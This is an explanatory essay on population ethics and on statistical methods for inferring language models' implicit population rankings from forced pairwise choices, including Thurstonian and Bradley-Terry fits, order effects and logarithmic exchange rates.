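# Eliciting the Implicit Population Rankings of Language Models

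## Ways of ranking populations

A population ranking orders possible populations from better to worse, where the populations may differ in size and in how well people live. For example, one future might contain 1,000 people, each at a welfare of 80, and another 100,000 people, each at a welfare of 1, on a scale where 0 marks a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. The larger population has more total welfare (100,000 units against 80,000), but everyone in the smaller one is far better off than anyone in the larger. Philosophers disagree about which future is better, and most of the modern debate goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). They call a theory that supplies such a ranking a population axiology. The wider field is population ethics, which *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) describes as the study of what is at issue when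 our actions can change who will come into existence.

Language models can also rank populations. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. After this training it is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it further to answer questions and follow instructions as an assistant would. An agent is a chat model that runs in a loop with tools. Its output can run code, search the web or send a message, and the results come back as new input.

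An implicit population ranking is a regularity in the choices a language model makes between possible future populations. For example, a model required to pick one future from each of several hundred pairs might choose the happier population until the other is fifty times its size. Researchers summarise such a pattern by fitting a utility function to the choices. The ranking need not match any theory the model states, and a chat model asked for its theory of population may well lay out several and endorse none. Nor does the ranking imply that the model feels or believes anything about the people in the question.

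Agents are of particular interest because some of their work bears on who will live and how well. *Population axiology*, a survey of the field by Greaves, gives ordinary examples of such decisions: whether life-saving resources should go to the young, who may still have children, or to the old, and how much to spend to keep climate change from reducing the number of people the Earth can sustain. An agent that drafts a health budget has to trade off the number of lives against their quality, and its users may never have told it how. Whether an implicit ranking guides the draft is an open question, but if one does, those users are relying on a population axiology they did not choose.

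### Welfare, the zero level and three kinds of choice

A welfare level is how good a person's whole life is for that person. Greaves notes that nearly all the literature describes a population by the number of people and the lifetime welfare of each, and holds other values such as desert or a shared culture fixed. Differences between the numbers assigned to welfare levels must be meaningful, so that the step from 1 to 3 is twice the step from 1 to 2. Some theories also need the scale to have a zero point.

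Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, sets zero at the welfare level of a life with no good or bad components. For a hedonist, that means a life with neither pleasure nor pain. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, also assign zero welfare to a life whose goods and bads cancel out. Which actual lives are near zero depends on the theory of welfare. A life of a few happy days is worth living for a hedonist, as Arrhenius points out, but may not be for someone who thinks a good life needs more than pleasure.

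The position of zero on the welfare scale can change the answer to the opening choice. Suppose the true zero lies at 2, so that lives at 1 are really at −1 and lives at 80 are really at 78. The large population's total welfare then falls from 100,000 to −100,000, which is lower than the smaller population's total. A person or model that pictures welfare 1 as misery is therefore answering a different question. Philosophers have had the same problem. Parfit sometimes described lives barely worth living as lives of "muzak and potatoes", and Chappell and colleagues cite an argument that such lives are not worth living at all.

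Choices also differ in whether they change who exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) illustrates the difference with two of Parfit's cases. In one, a pregnant woman is ill, and a simple treatment will spare her child a permanent disability. The same child will exist either way, and the reason to treat her is that this child will have a better life. In the other, a woman who is not yet pregnant has an illness that will disable any child she conceives now. If she waits a few months, she will have a healthy child, but it will be a different child, from a different egg and sperm. Waiting is not better for the child she would otherwise have had, who will never exist. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. He thought that the change of identity should make no difference and that she ought to wait.

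Both cases keep the number of people fixed, but in the opening choice the number differs between the populations. Some theories disagree only when the number differs. Total and average welfare, for example, always rank populations of equal size the same way, because the average is the total divided by the same number for each. A choice between two populations of a million people each therefore can't show whether a person or a model ranks by total or average welfare.

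### Five views

If N is the number of people and w is the welfare of each, four of the five main views have a short formula. The table applies them to the opening choice. For illustration, it uses a critical level α of 5 and a variable-value function g, due to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, that levels off at 10.

| View | Value of a population | 1,000 people at 80 | 100,000 people at 1 | Better population |
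|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | N × w | 80,000 | 100,000 | large |
| Average | w | 80 | 1 | small |
| Variable-value | g(N) × w | 800 | 10 | small |
| Critical-level | N × (w − α) | 75,000 | −400,000 | small |
| Person-affecting | no single formula | – | – | depends on who exists in both |

On the total view, the better population has the larger sum of welfare. The view is appealing because a life worth living is a good thing, and more of a good thing is better. It also handles the case of the woman who could wait, since the child with the better life adds more to the sum. But it implies what Parfit named the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of very good lives, however large, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Sakamoto (2022), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, shows that the numbers need not be very large, since 101 people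 at welfare 1 outweigh 10 people at welfare 10. Defenders of the total view reply that people's intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable, and that people hear "barely worth living" as "bad" when it means slightly good. Both replies have some force, though the first has less against an example with only 101 people.

The average view ranks populations by welfare per person. On this view, no number of mediocre lives can make up for a lower quality of life, so it avoids the repugnant conclusion, which is its appeal. Few philosophers support it, because its other consequences look at least as bad. It ranks a world with one ecstatic person above a world with ten billion people who are each very slightly less happy. It also implies that if one person lives in agony, adding a million people in very slightly milder agony makes the world better, because the average rises.

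The average view also implies what Arrhenius named the sadistic conclusion, that adding people with negative welfare can be better than adding people with positive welfare when the existing people are unaffected. In Sakamoto's example, a population has 10 people at welfare 10. Adding 100 people at welfare 1 lowers the average to about 1.8, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9. Chappell and colleagues think the name is misleading, because the problem is that the view treats some good lives as a loss, not that it treats suffering as a gain.

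Variable-value views are meant to combine the advantages of the total and average views. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, starts from the idea, which he thinks many people share, that an increase in population is worth more when there are few people than when there are many. So g rises with N, but more and more slowly, towards a ceiling. Ng's version is g(N) = 1 + k + k² + … + k^(N−1), with k between 0 and 1 and the ceiling at 1/(1 − k). The view behaves like the total view when there are few people and like the average view when there are many. It avoids the repugnant conclusion because any number of lives at a tiny welfare ε is worth at most the ceiling times ε.

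The table uses k = 0.9, which puts g at its ceiling for both populations, so the small one ranks much higher. A different k can reverse this ranking. The large population ranks higher whenever g is more than 80 times as great at 100,000 people as at 1,000, which happens with Ng's function once the ceiling passes roughly 213,000. Predicting how someone with a variable-value view would make the opening choice therefore requires knowing the population size at which g levels off. The view also leads to the sadistic conclusion. Arrhenius gives an example with k = 0.9 that starts with one person at welfare 100. Adding one person at −1 gives a value of about 94, which is higher than the value of about 92 from adding two people at +1.

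The critical-level view adds up welfare as the total view does, but first subtracts a fixed positive level α from the welfare of each life. An added life therefore improves a population only if its welfare exceeds α. The value of adding a life depends only on that life's welfare, not on how many other people there are, which many people will find attractive. In the opening choice, any α above about 0.2 makes the small population better. But adding lives between 0 and α makes the world worse, although the people who live them are glad to be alive. With α at 5, adding 100 people at welfare 4 subtracts 100 from the value of the world, while adding ten people at −3 subtracts only 80. This is the sadistic conclusion again, and it gets worse as α rises. If α is low, a large enough population of lives just above α is better than any population of excellent ones, which is hardly an improvement on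 Parfit's original repugnant conclusion. Greaves treats the choice of α as a real dilemma for the view. Some philosophers replace the level with a range, so that adding a life inside the range makes the world neither better nor worse, nor exactly as good. Their views avoid both conclusions, but cannot rank a paradise above an enormous population of barely worthwhile lives.

In *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022) give a single formula that covers all four views when everyone in a population has the same welfare: f(N) × (w − γ). Here N is the population's size, w is each person's welfare, γ is a reference level of welfare, and f never falls as N grows. The formula gives the total view when f(N) = N and γ = 0, the critical-level view when f(N) = N and γ is positive, the average view when f is constant, and Hurka's view when f levels off. Within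 this family, describing how someone ranks such populations requires finding how fast f grows and the value of γ. Bossert and colleagues also prove that every member of the family that avoids the repugnant conclusion implies the sadistic one, given the mild condition that inequalities in some original group become negligible as the population becomes very large.

On person-affecting views, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone, so creating a happy person is not in itself an improvement. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." The answer to the opening choice then depends on whether anyone lives in both futures, which the question doesn't specify. If the 1,000 people of the small population would also be among the 100,000, the small population is better, because their welfare would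 fall from 80 to 1 in the large one and the other 99,000 people have no claim to exist. One version of the view ranks outcomes by total harm, where less is better. It takes the gap between each existing person's welfare in an outcome and the highest welfare she has in any available outcome, then adds up the gaps. The small population scores 0 and the large one 79,000.

If the two futures have nobody in common, both scores are 0 and the populations tie. Other versions treat the populations as incomparable. Greaves objects that on such reasoning a future of bliss is no better than an equally large future of torment with different people in it. Even the idea of neutrality is hard to state without contradiction. Suppose adding a person always leaves the world exactly as good as before. Then adding her at welfare 5 and adding her at welfare 100 are both as good as not adding her, so they are as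 good as each other, which is plainly false.

Many who like the slogan do not extend it to suffering. They hold the procreation asymmetry, which says that it is bad to create people with negative welfare but not good to create people with positive welfare. The first half is hard to deny, and the second matches how many people think about having children. Chappell and colleagues describe a world where nearly everyone has an excellent life and a few people have a rare disease that makes life not worth living. The simplest form of the asymmetry has the awkward result that an empty world would be better, because only the bad lives count.

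### Why no ordering satisfies everyone

Parfit's mere addition argument reaches the repugnant conclusion without assuming the total view. It starts with 1,000 people at welfare level 80. Adding another 1,000 people at 60, while leaving the original people as they were, surely does not make things worse. Moving all 2,000 people to 71 is then an improvement, because it raises total and average welfare and makes everyone equal. So 2,000 people at 71 are better than 1,000 people at 80. Repeating the two steps often enough leads to an immense population that is better than the original, though its lives are barely worth living. In *The Repugnant Conclusion*, Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) therefore treat the conclusion as a problem for every moral theory on which welfare matters, not just for utilitarianism.

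Arrhenius turned this kind of puzzle into theorems. His theorem of 2000 covers theories that rank populations by welfare alone, and shows that any of them that meets three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three counterintuitive conclusions. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves a stronger result from five conditions that are individually very hard to reject. In plain words:

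- If two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal with everyone in it better off than everyone in the other, it is better.
- For some number of people, a slight gain to one person does not justify dropping all of them from excellent lives to barely worthwhile ones.
- A slight loss to one well-off person is acceptable if enough worse-off people rise to the level where that person ends up.
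- Some amount of suffering is bad enough that adding it is never better than adding people with lives worth living, however many.
- Whatever population exists already, adding some group of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of barely worthwhile ones.

No ordering of populations meets all five conditions. The total view fails the fifth because enough barely worthwhile lives outweigh both the excellent lives and the terrible ones. The average, variable-value and critical-level views fail the fourth because, under each of them, adding enough mildly good lives can be worse than adding a fixed amount of misery.

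The theorems still allow an ordering to avoid some pairs of bad conclusions. Sakamoto constructs one that avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion and satisfies standard requirements of fairness and continuity. It adds a bounded function of total welfare to a term resembling a geometric mean, which is zero if anyone has zero or negative welfare. Adding one neutral life to a flourishing world can therefore remove much of its value. Sakamoto presents the ordering only to prove that avoiding both conclusions is possible, and does not recommend it.

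Every way of escaping these theorems has a drawback. Greaves points out that all theorems of this kind assume that the repugnant conclusion, or a close relative, is false, so accepting those conclusions escapes all the theorems at once, and several philosophers now do so. For the 2011 theorem, this means accepting more than Parfit's conclusion, because the total view also prefers a world with any number of horribly suffering people to a paradise, provided that the first world also contains enough lives barely worth living. Other philosophers deny that two populations can always be ranked, or let the ranking of two outcomes depend on which others are available. Any single complete ordering will include a verdict that most people reject, so such a verdict in a model's fitted ranking is not by itself evidence that the fit is bad or the model incoherent.

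## From pairwise choices to a utility function

Recovering an implicit ranking requires turning thousands of separate answers into one ordering. In *Utility Engineering*, a group led by the Center for AI Safety (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) set out a procedure for this and applied it to 23 chat models, all from 2024 or earlier. They wrote 500 possible outcomes as short sentences. Some are personal ("You receive a kayak"), some are political, and some concern the whole world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid impact. The procedure is the same whatever the sentences describe, so it can also be used to rank populations.

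Those sentences need careful wording, because each states one fact and leaves the reader to assume the rest. Mazeika and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study. For example, a model that treats cancer as already curable may assign little utility to news of a cure. The ambiguity is worse with populations. "1,000 people live at a welfare of 80" might describe a group added to the eight billion people now alive, or it might describe all of humanity. The second reading is a catastrophe on the total view and possibly an improvement on the average view. An outcome therefore has to describe the entire population, or state that everyone else is the same in both options.

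### The forced choice

Each question introduces two outcomes as observations about the state of the world and asks, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" It then lists the outcomes as Option A and Option B and ends with an instruction to respond with only "A" or "B". This is a forced choice, so the format doesn't allow a tie, a refusal or an explanation. It measures stated preferences, since nothing happens to anyone as a result of the answer. Economists contrast these with revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do.

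A single answer per pair would not show how firm a preference is. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word and then draws a word at random. When a setting called temperature is 1, the draw follows the computed probabilities, and when it is 0, the model always picks the most probable word. Mazeika and colleagues use temperature 1 and ask each question ten times, then swap the two outcomes and ask ten more times. If outcome x wins nine times as Option A and seven times as Option B, its share is 16 out of 20, or 80%.

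Twenty answers give only a rough estimate for a single pair. A model with no preference between the two outcomes would split 12 to 8, or more unevenly, about half the time. But each outcome appears in about 36 pairs, so many of these errors cancel in the final fit. In preliminary tests, taking more than twenty answers changed the utilities very little. Changing the temperature also made almost no difference, with correlations above 0.99 between the fitted means. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the number of samples mattered more than the temperature.

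Asking about every pair would be expensive. Among 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, and at twenty answers each that comes to about 2.5 million questions. Mazeika and colleagues instead let earlier answers determine which pairs come next:

1. Each outcome meets two others at random, which makes 500 pairs, and a computer fits provisional utilities to the answers.
2. Among the pairs not yet asked, the program looks for those whose provisional utilities are close (the lowest 10% of differences) and whose outcomes have had few comparisons so far (the lowest 20%).
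3. It asks about a batch of up to 500 of these. If too few pairs qualify, it loosens both limits, and it fills any remaining places with random pairs.
4. It refits the utilities and returns to step 2.

The program can stop after 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total, because it focuses on outcomes with similar estimated utilities. A choice between two such outcomes can change their order, while a choice between a kayak and an asteroid impact adds little information. For the same number of questions, this adaptive selection gave more accurate utilities than random selection. An optional last step fills in unasked pairs with the fit's confident predictions. These are not observations and should be kept separate from the model's real answers.

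Adaptive selection is useful for population rankings because it concentrates questions near the point where a model switches from choosing a small, happy population to choosing a large, less happy one. But it doesn't take population theory into account, so if two axiologies disagree about only a few pairs, it may never select those pairs.

### When the answer follows the letter

Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever was listed as Option A. It chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, regardless of the order. Mazeika and colleagues found similar order effects in other pairs where a model had no clear preference. In these pairs, GPT-4o tended towards A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Order effects were rarer in larger models.

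Mazeika and colleagues interpret the repeated letter as a sign of indifference. A person who has to choose between two equally good options on a form may always tick the first box. Averaging over the two orders then gives each outcome ten votes out of twenty, as it should for a tie. As evidence, they fitted utilities with and without the averaging. Across a wide range of models, averaging markedly improved held-out accuracy, the share of choices kept out of the fitting that the utilities predict correctly.

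This is a good reason to average, but it is weaker evidence of indifference than they think. A habit of answering "A" would also worsen the fit, and averaging would cancel it just as well. The dollar example shows that the model drops the habit once one option is clearly better, but not what it does when the difference is smaller.

Alternatively, the model may have no preference between the two options, which is different from ranking them as equal. If it ranks $3,000 and the car as exactly equal, it should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders, whereas if it has no preference, the extra $100 may not change its answer from "A" in either order. The published example can't distinguish these cases because the nearest sums on either side are $1,000 and $10,000. Testing sums in between would show over how wide a range the answer depends on the option's letter, and a wide range would count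 against an exactly equal ranking.

The difference matters for critical-level views that use a range instead of a single level. Suppose a model's choices matched such a view, with a range from 0 to 5. The model would have no preference between adding ten people at welfare 1 and adding nobody, or between adding ten people at welfare 4 and adding nobody. It would still prefer the ten people at 4 to the ten people at 1. After averaging, both additions would tie with adding nobody, but the addition at welfare 4 would beat the one at welfare 1. No utility function can reproduce that pattern, so the fitted function would be a compromise that still gives a complete ranking.

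A strong letter bias may also hide a real preference. Suppose a model chooses population x 99% of the time when x is Option A, and 7% of the time when x is Option B. The model leans somewhat towards x, since x wins 99% of the time as Option A and its rival wins only 93% of the time as Option A. But the average for x is 53%, close to a tie, so averaging may have hidden most of the preference. Publishing the results for each order, as well as the average, would let readers check.

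### The Thurstonian model

The next step turns the shares into numbers. A Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities instead of a single value. The middle of the curve, μ, is the outcome's fitted utility. The variance, σ², describes how much the utility varies from one question to the next. In each comparison the Thurstonian model draws one value from each outcome's curve, and the outcome with the higher value wins. If the two draws are independent, their difference also follows a bell curve, with mean μ_x − μ_y and variance σ_x² + σ_y². The probability that x wins is therefore

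P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose x has a fitted utility 1 higher than y, and both variances are 1. Dividing 1 by √2 gives about 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is about 0.76, so x should win 76% of the time. If the variances are only 0.25 each, the same difference gives 92%, because there is less noise. With equal utilities the result is 50%, whatever the variances.

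A fit can also predict choices that were not tested. Suppose x beats y 76% of the time, y beats a third outcome z 76% of the time, and all the variances are 1. Then x is 1 above y and y is 1 above z in mean utility, so x is 2 above z and should beat it 92% of the time. If x beats z only 60% of the time, no set of utilities with these variances will reproduce all three results. The fitting program searches for the means and variances that best match all the observed shares. For 500 outcomes, it estimates 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each, from 8,965 shares.

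The formula uses only differences between means relative to the noise. Adding 10 to every mean leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every mean and every standard deviation. The zero and unit of fitted utility are therefore conventions. A fitted utility of zero need not correspond to the zero welfare level, and a negative fitted utility need not mean that the model treats the population as bad. To find out whether a model treats an added life as an improvement, a researcher has to include the populations with and without that life among the outcomes and compare them.

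The formula also relies on Mazeika and colleagues' assumption that the draws are independent. This is more plausible for a kayak and an interest-rate rise than for two population sentences that differ only in their numbers. Anything in the shared wording that raises one population's utility on a given question will probably raise the other's too, and that part of the noise cancels. If the draws have a correlation of 0.5, a utility difference of 1 gives a choice probability of 84% instead of 76%. An analyst who assumed independence would then estimate the difference as 1.4. This would exaggerate the gaps between similarly worded outcomes but would not change the order.

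### The Bradley-Terry model

The main alternative is the Bradley-Terry model, a version of which many chess rating systems use. It gives each outcome one number, u, and no variance of its own:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_x − u_y))

A utility difference of 1 gives x a 73% chance of winning. The odds of x winning are e raised to the power of the difference, so each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

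The Thurstonian model is more flexible than the Bradley-Terry model because it gives each outcome its own variance. If an outcome is described confusingly, the language model may answer erratically whenever that outcome is compared with another. A Thurstonian model can account for this by giving the outcome a large variance, which moves all its predicted shares towards 50%, whereas a Bradley-Terry model can only move the outcome up or down the scale. However, the Thurstonian model requires estimating twice as many numbers from the same answers.

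In both models, the outcome with the higher number wins more than half the time, so their rankings will usually match, but the distances between outcomes match less closely. The table shows the difference each model gives for the same share of choices. Its unit is the difference that makes x win 76% of the time, and the Thurstonian variances are all equal.

| Share of choices for x | Difference, Thurstonian | Difference, Bradley-Terry |
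|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 76% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1.81 | 1.91 |
| 99% | 3.29 | 3.99 |
| 99.9% | 4.37 | 5.99 |

The Thurstonian and Bradley-Terry models give similar utility differences for choice probabilities up to about 90%, but at 99.9% the Bradley-Terry difference is more than a third larger. Twenty answers per pair are too few to tell which of the table's lower rows applies. A language model that chooses x 86% of the time will choose it in all twenty answers about 5% of the time, so a unanimous result is compatible with a Thurstonian difference of 1.5 or of 4.4. Most of the information about utility differences therefore comes from pairs with mixed answers, and the fit has to estimate large differences by linking these pairs together.

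### Held-out accuracy

To test a fit, Mazeika and colleagues set aside randomly chosen pairs that play no part in the fitting. For each of these they reduce the predicted share and the observed share to a plain verdict, x or y, and count how often the verdicts match. For GPT-4o the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of the verdicts. For comparison, they fitted utilities to a simulated model that answered by coin flip, and the result was 50.3%. GPT-4o was also much more decisive. On average 90.3% of its answers to a pair went to the same outcome, against 58.7% for the coin flips. (The coin-flip figure is above 50% because twenty flips seldom split exactly evenly.)

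An accuracy of 92% is strong evidence that the answers follow some ordering, since random answers would not produce one. It is weaker evidence that the ranking is precise, because two outcomes picked at random from 500 are usually far apart in the ranking, and such pairs are easy to predict. The pairs that matter for a study of populations are mostly the hard ones, which trade off the number of people against how good their lives are, and accuracy on those could be much lower. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs that the fit places close together would help.

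Held-out accuracy also tests only the order of the options. A predicted share of 51% and one of 99% both count as correct if x wins the majority, so a fit can score well even when the gaps between its utilities are badly wrong. Comparing the predicted probabilities with the observed shares would be a stricter test. High accuracy does not show that the ordering has much to do with welfare, either. If a model always chose the option with more people, regardless of how well they lived, the fit would still reach 100%.

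### What the gaps mean

A utility function is ordinal if only the order of its numbers is meaningful, and cardinal if the sizes of the gaps between them are meaningful too. Consistent choices between guaranteed outcomes give only an ordinal function. If a model ranks three populations, the utilities 0, 1 and 2 describe its choices as well as 0, 1 and 50 do. Formally, as Mazeika and colleagues state, coherent preferences determine a utility function only up to transformations that preserve the order.

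A Thurstonian fit estimates the utility gap between two outcomes by assuming that the less consistently a model chooses between them, the closer they are in utility. This assumption is often reasonable, but it fails when some comparisons are easier than others for reasons other than the size of the gap. For example, a model that counts extra happy people as an improvement might always choose 1,001 people at welfare 80 over 1,000 people at welfare 80, because the larger population is better in one respect and worse in none, although one extra person is a tiny gain. The same model might split 55 to 45 between 1,000 people at welfare 80 and 100,000 people at welfare 1, because one population has higher welfare per person and the other is larger, even if the difference in utility is large. The fit would infer a large gap in the first case and a small one in the second.

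The noise also depends on the sampling temperature, which has nothing to do with values. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds between the two letters, so a probability of 76% becomes 91%. In a Bradley-Terry model, this doubles the difference in utility between the two options. The high correlations that Mazeika and colleagues found across temperatures do not rule this out, because doubling every utility leaves a correlation unchanged.

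Much of population axiology requires only the order of outcomes, such as whether 100,000 people at welfare level 1 are better than 1,000 people at level 80. An exchange rate between two goods also depends only on order, because it gives the amounts at which they rank equally. But a claim about the shape of a curve, such as that fitted utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, depends on the size of the gaps between utilities.

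### Testing the gaps with lotteries

The standard way to give the gaps a meaning, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is to offer choices between lotteries. Suppose a model ranks future A above B and B above C. It then chooses between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If the model is indifferent when p is 0.8, B lies four-fifths of the way from C to A. If it were indifferent at 0.5, B would lie halfway. The ranking is the same in both cases, but the choices differ, so the size of the gap between B and C now reflects the model's choices.

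This works only if the model satisfies the expected-utility property, meaning that the utility of a lottery equals the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by including lotteries among the outcomes, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0. They obtained a utility for each lottery from forced choices and compared it with the weighted average utility of its outcomes. If $100 has a utility of 0.6 and $0 has a utility of 0.2, the lottery should have a utility of 0.4, and a measured utility of 0.3 would be an error of 0.1.

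The average error was smaller in more capable models. Its correlation with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, was −0.87. Mazeika and colleagues also tested implicit lotteries, which state no probabilities. For instance, they compared the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election with the average utility of the individual candidates winning. The error again fell with capability (correlation −0.68).

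These results give the fitted gaps some support. If the property held exactly, the utilities inferred from noise would agree with those inferred from gambles, and there is no reason to expect that by chance. But the error falls without reaching zero, and part of the fall may come from better estimates, since weaker models give noisier answers and so noisier utilities. The test is also fairly easy to do well on, because any sensible ranking puts a 50–50 lottery between its two outcomes, which limits the error to half the distance between them. A tougher test would compare the models with a rule that places each lottery at a random point between its outcomes.

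Without further assumptions, choices between lotteries over populations can't separate how a model values additional people from how it treats risk. Suppose a model prefers a guaranteed future of 1,000 happy people to an even chance of 3,000 happy people or nobody. Each additional person may add less value in its ranking, as on a variable-value view, or the model may rank populations by total welfare and avoid risk when lives are at stake. Expected-utility theory represents both possibilities with the same utility curve.

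### Other ways of asking

Offering "equal" as a third answer would reduce some of the problems with order effects, since a model would no longer need to use a letter to mark a tie. A Thurstonian model can include this answer by predicting "equal" whenever the two drawn utilities differ by less than a fixed threshold. With variances of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, two outcomes with identical means should produce "equal" about 28% of the time. But "equal" is also a safe answer. Mazeika and colleagues note that models asked outright may deny valuing one group's lives above another's, and such models might answer "equal" for the very pairs that interest population theorists. Unless the model could also choose "cannot compare", its "equal" answers would not distinguish populations of equal value from populations that cannot be ranked.

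Rating 500 populations from 0 to 100 takes 500 questions, or 10,000 with twenty samples each, compared with 179,300 answers for the adaptive procedure. Using ratings to measure the gaps between populations still requires an assumption, in this case that a step from 40 to 50 means as much as a step from 80 to 90. A model that gives 95 to every flourishing population, whatever its size, may be ranking them as equal or may have too little room left on the scale to separate them. Ratings are probably most useful for checking whether a different kind of question produces the same order.

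Researchers with access to a model's probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word) can skip the sampling. They take the probabilities that the next token is "A" and that it is "B", and rescale them to add up to 1. This gives the share that sampling at temperature 1 would approach after very many answers, and it takes one run for each order of the options instead of ten. It can also distinguish 99% from 99.9%, which twenty samples can't. But some developers don't release these probabilities, and the method doesn't work in this simple form when a model reasons before answering, because the final letter then depends on the reasoning.

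Whether to let the model reason before answering depends on what the researcher wants to know. A chat model told to respond only with a letter has no space to reason. Given that space, it could work out that the larger of two populations has more total welfare, but cite the repugnant conclusion as a reason to choose the smaller one. The answer would then reflect an explicit argument instead of an immediate response, and it might better predict the choices of an agent that reasons before it acts. It would not necessarily improve estimates of the distances between utilities. A Thurstonian fit needs mixed answers to estimate those distances, and there will be few if the reasoning nearly always reaches the same conclusion.

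### Modelling the errors along with the preferences

All these methods have to decide how much of an answer reflects a preference and how much is error. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate the two together. Their subject is money and the environment, not populations. They studied three language models of about 30 billion parameters each in fifteen economic choice tasks and in three games with a scripted partner. A utility function gives weights to the model's own payoff, the partner's payoff, inequality and environmental outcomes. Separate parameters describe how a model departs from choosing the best option. For one-off choices there are two of these, and with two options the rule becomes

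P(x over y) = (1 − ε) / (1 + e^−β(q_x − q_y)) + ε/2

Here q is the utility of an option, and β is precision, or how closely choices follow utility. The lapse rate ε is the share of answers that don't depend on the options. When ε = 0, this is the Bradley-Terry model with an explicit precision parameter.

Doubling every utility and halving the precision β leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the data cannot determine both β and the scale of the utilities. Abels and colleagues fix the scale by making the absolute values of the main weights add up to 1, so their estimates are relative priorities.

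Lapses add a further ambiguity. If a model chooses x 95% of the time, the utility gap may be moderate with no lapses, or it may be enormous, with the model answering at random 10% of the time and so choosing the other option in half of those cases. A single pair isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but if the model never exceeds 95% even on the easiest pairs in a study, lapses are the better explanation. A fit without a lapse rate would then underestimate the largest utility gaps.

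In the games, the model of Abels and colleagues also adds a term to the log-odds of the previous action to account for repetition. A fit could account for letter bias in the same way. In the earlier example, x won 99% of the time as Option A and 7% of the time as Option B, which are log-odds of about 4.6 and −2.6. The midpoint, 1.0, is the preference for x, and the distance of 3.6 on either side is the effect of the letter. Without that effect, x would win 73% of the time, whereas averaging the shares gives 53%. Token probabilities would be precise enough for this calculation, but ten samples per order would not, because a true share of 99% usually shows up as ten out of ten, which makes the log-odds infinite.

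Joint estimation predicted unseen choices in the games better than versions that left out some of the errors or assumed perfect planning. Even so, preferences from the choice tasks did not carry over to the games. When given no instructions about what to value in the tasks, all three models weighted their own payoff and their partner's about equally, but in every game the weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. Abels and colleagues then used the utilities fitted to the tasks to predict choices in the final round, when there are no later rounds to plan for, and the models still earned more for themselves than predicted.

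## How fitted value rises with the number of lives

A Thurstonian fit gives every outcome its own utility, and nothing in the fitting connects "10 people are saved" with "100 people are saved". Any pattern across the numbers has to come from the model's choices. To look for one, Mazeika and colleagues wrote families of outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X might be lives in a particular country or years of healthy life for a particular person. Within a family, they found, fitted utility often stays very close to a logarithmic curve:

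U(N) = a ln N + b

The natural logarithm of 1 is 0, so b is the utility of a single unit. The slope a determines how fast utility rises from there. Multiplying N by ten adds 2.3a and doubling it adds 0.69a, whatever the starting count. Going from 1 life saved to 2 therefore adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Fitted utilities don't support reading this as a literal claim about what lives are worth, which would be alarming.

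Mazeika and colleagues use the curve for both lives and quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in full health as one and a year in poor health as a fraction of one. A person may well gain less from a ninetieth good year than from a thirtieth, which would explain a bend in the curve for one person's years. That explanation doesn't apply to lives, because the hundredth person saved from death gains as much as the first. The plot that Mazeika and colleagues offer as evidence of a close fit shows amounts of well-being for individuals, not numbers of lives.

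They also drop any good whose curve has a mean squared error (the average squared distance between the fitted utilities and the curve) above 0.05, and publish no exchange rate for it. Their utilities run from about −3 to 3, so the cut-off allows a typical error of about 0.22. This is fairly strict for a steep curve but lax for a flat one, because if utility barely changes with N, almost any flat line will pass whether or not a logarithm is the right shape. Flat curves also produce the least reliable exchange rates.

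### From two curves to an exchange rate

An exchange rate gives the number of units of Y that have the same fitted utility as some number of units of X. The two curves therefore have to be equal:

a_X ln N_X + b_X = a_Y ln N_Y + b_Y

Moving b_Y to the left, dividing by a_Y and taking exponentials gives

N_Y = exp((b_X − b_Y) / a_Y) × N_X^(a_X / a_Y)

When the slopes are equal, the exponent on N_X is 1, so N_Y is a fixed multiple of N_X. For example, if both slopes are 0.5 and the intercepts differ by 1.15, the multiple is exp(1.15 / 0.5) = exp(2.3), or about 10, so ten units of Y match one unit of X. If both slopes are 0.25 and the intercepts still differ by 1.15, the multiple is exp(4.6), or about 100.

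The preference between one X and one Y is the same in both examples. With variances of 1, a gap of 1.15 means the model picks X 79% of the time. The rates differ tenfold only because the second model responds half as strongly to the number of lives. A rate of 100 can therefore come from a strong preference for X, or from a mild preference in a model whose choices hardly depend on how many lives are at stake. Publishing the slopes next to the rates would let readers distinguish the two cases.

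Small errors in a low slope also change the rate a lot. If the true slope is 0.20 instead of 0.25, the rate in the second example is about 310, and if it is 0.30, the rate is about 46. Around a slope of 0.5, the same error of 0.05 keeps the rate between about 8 and 13.

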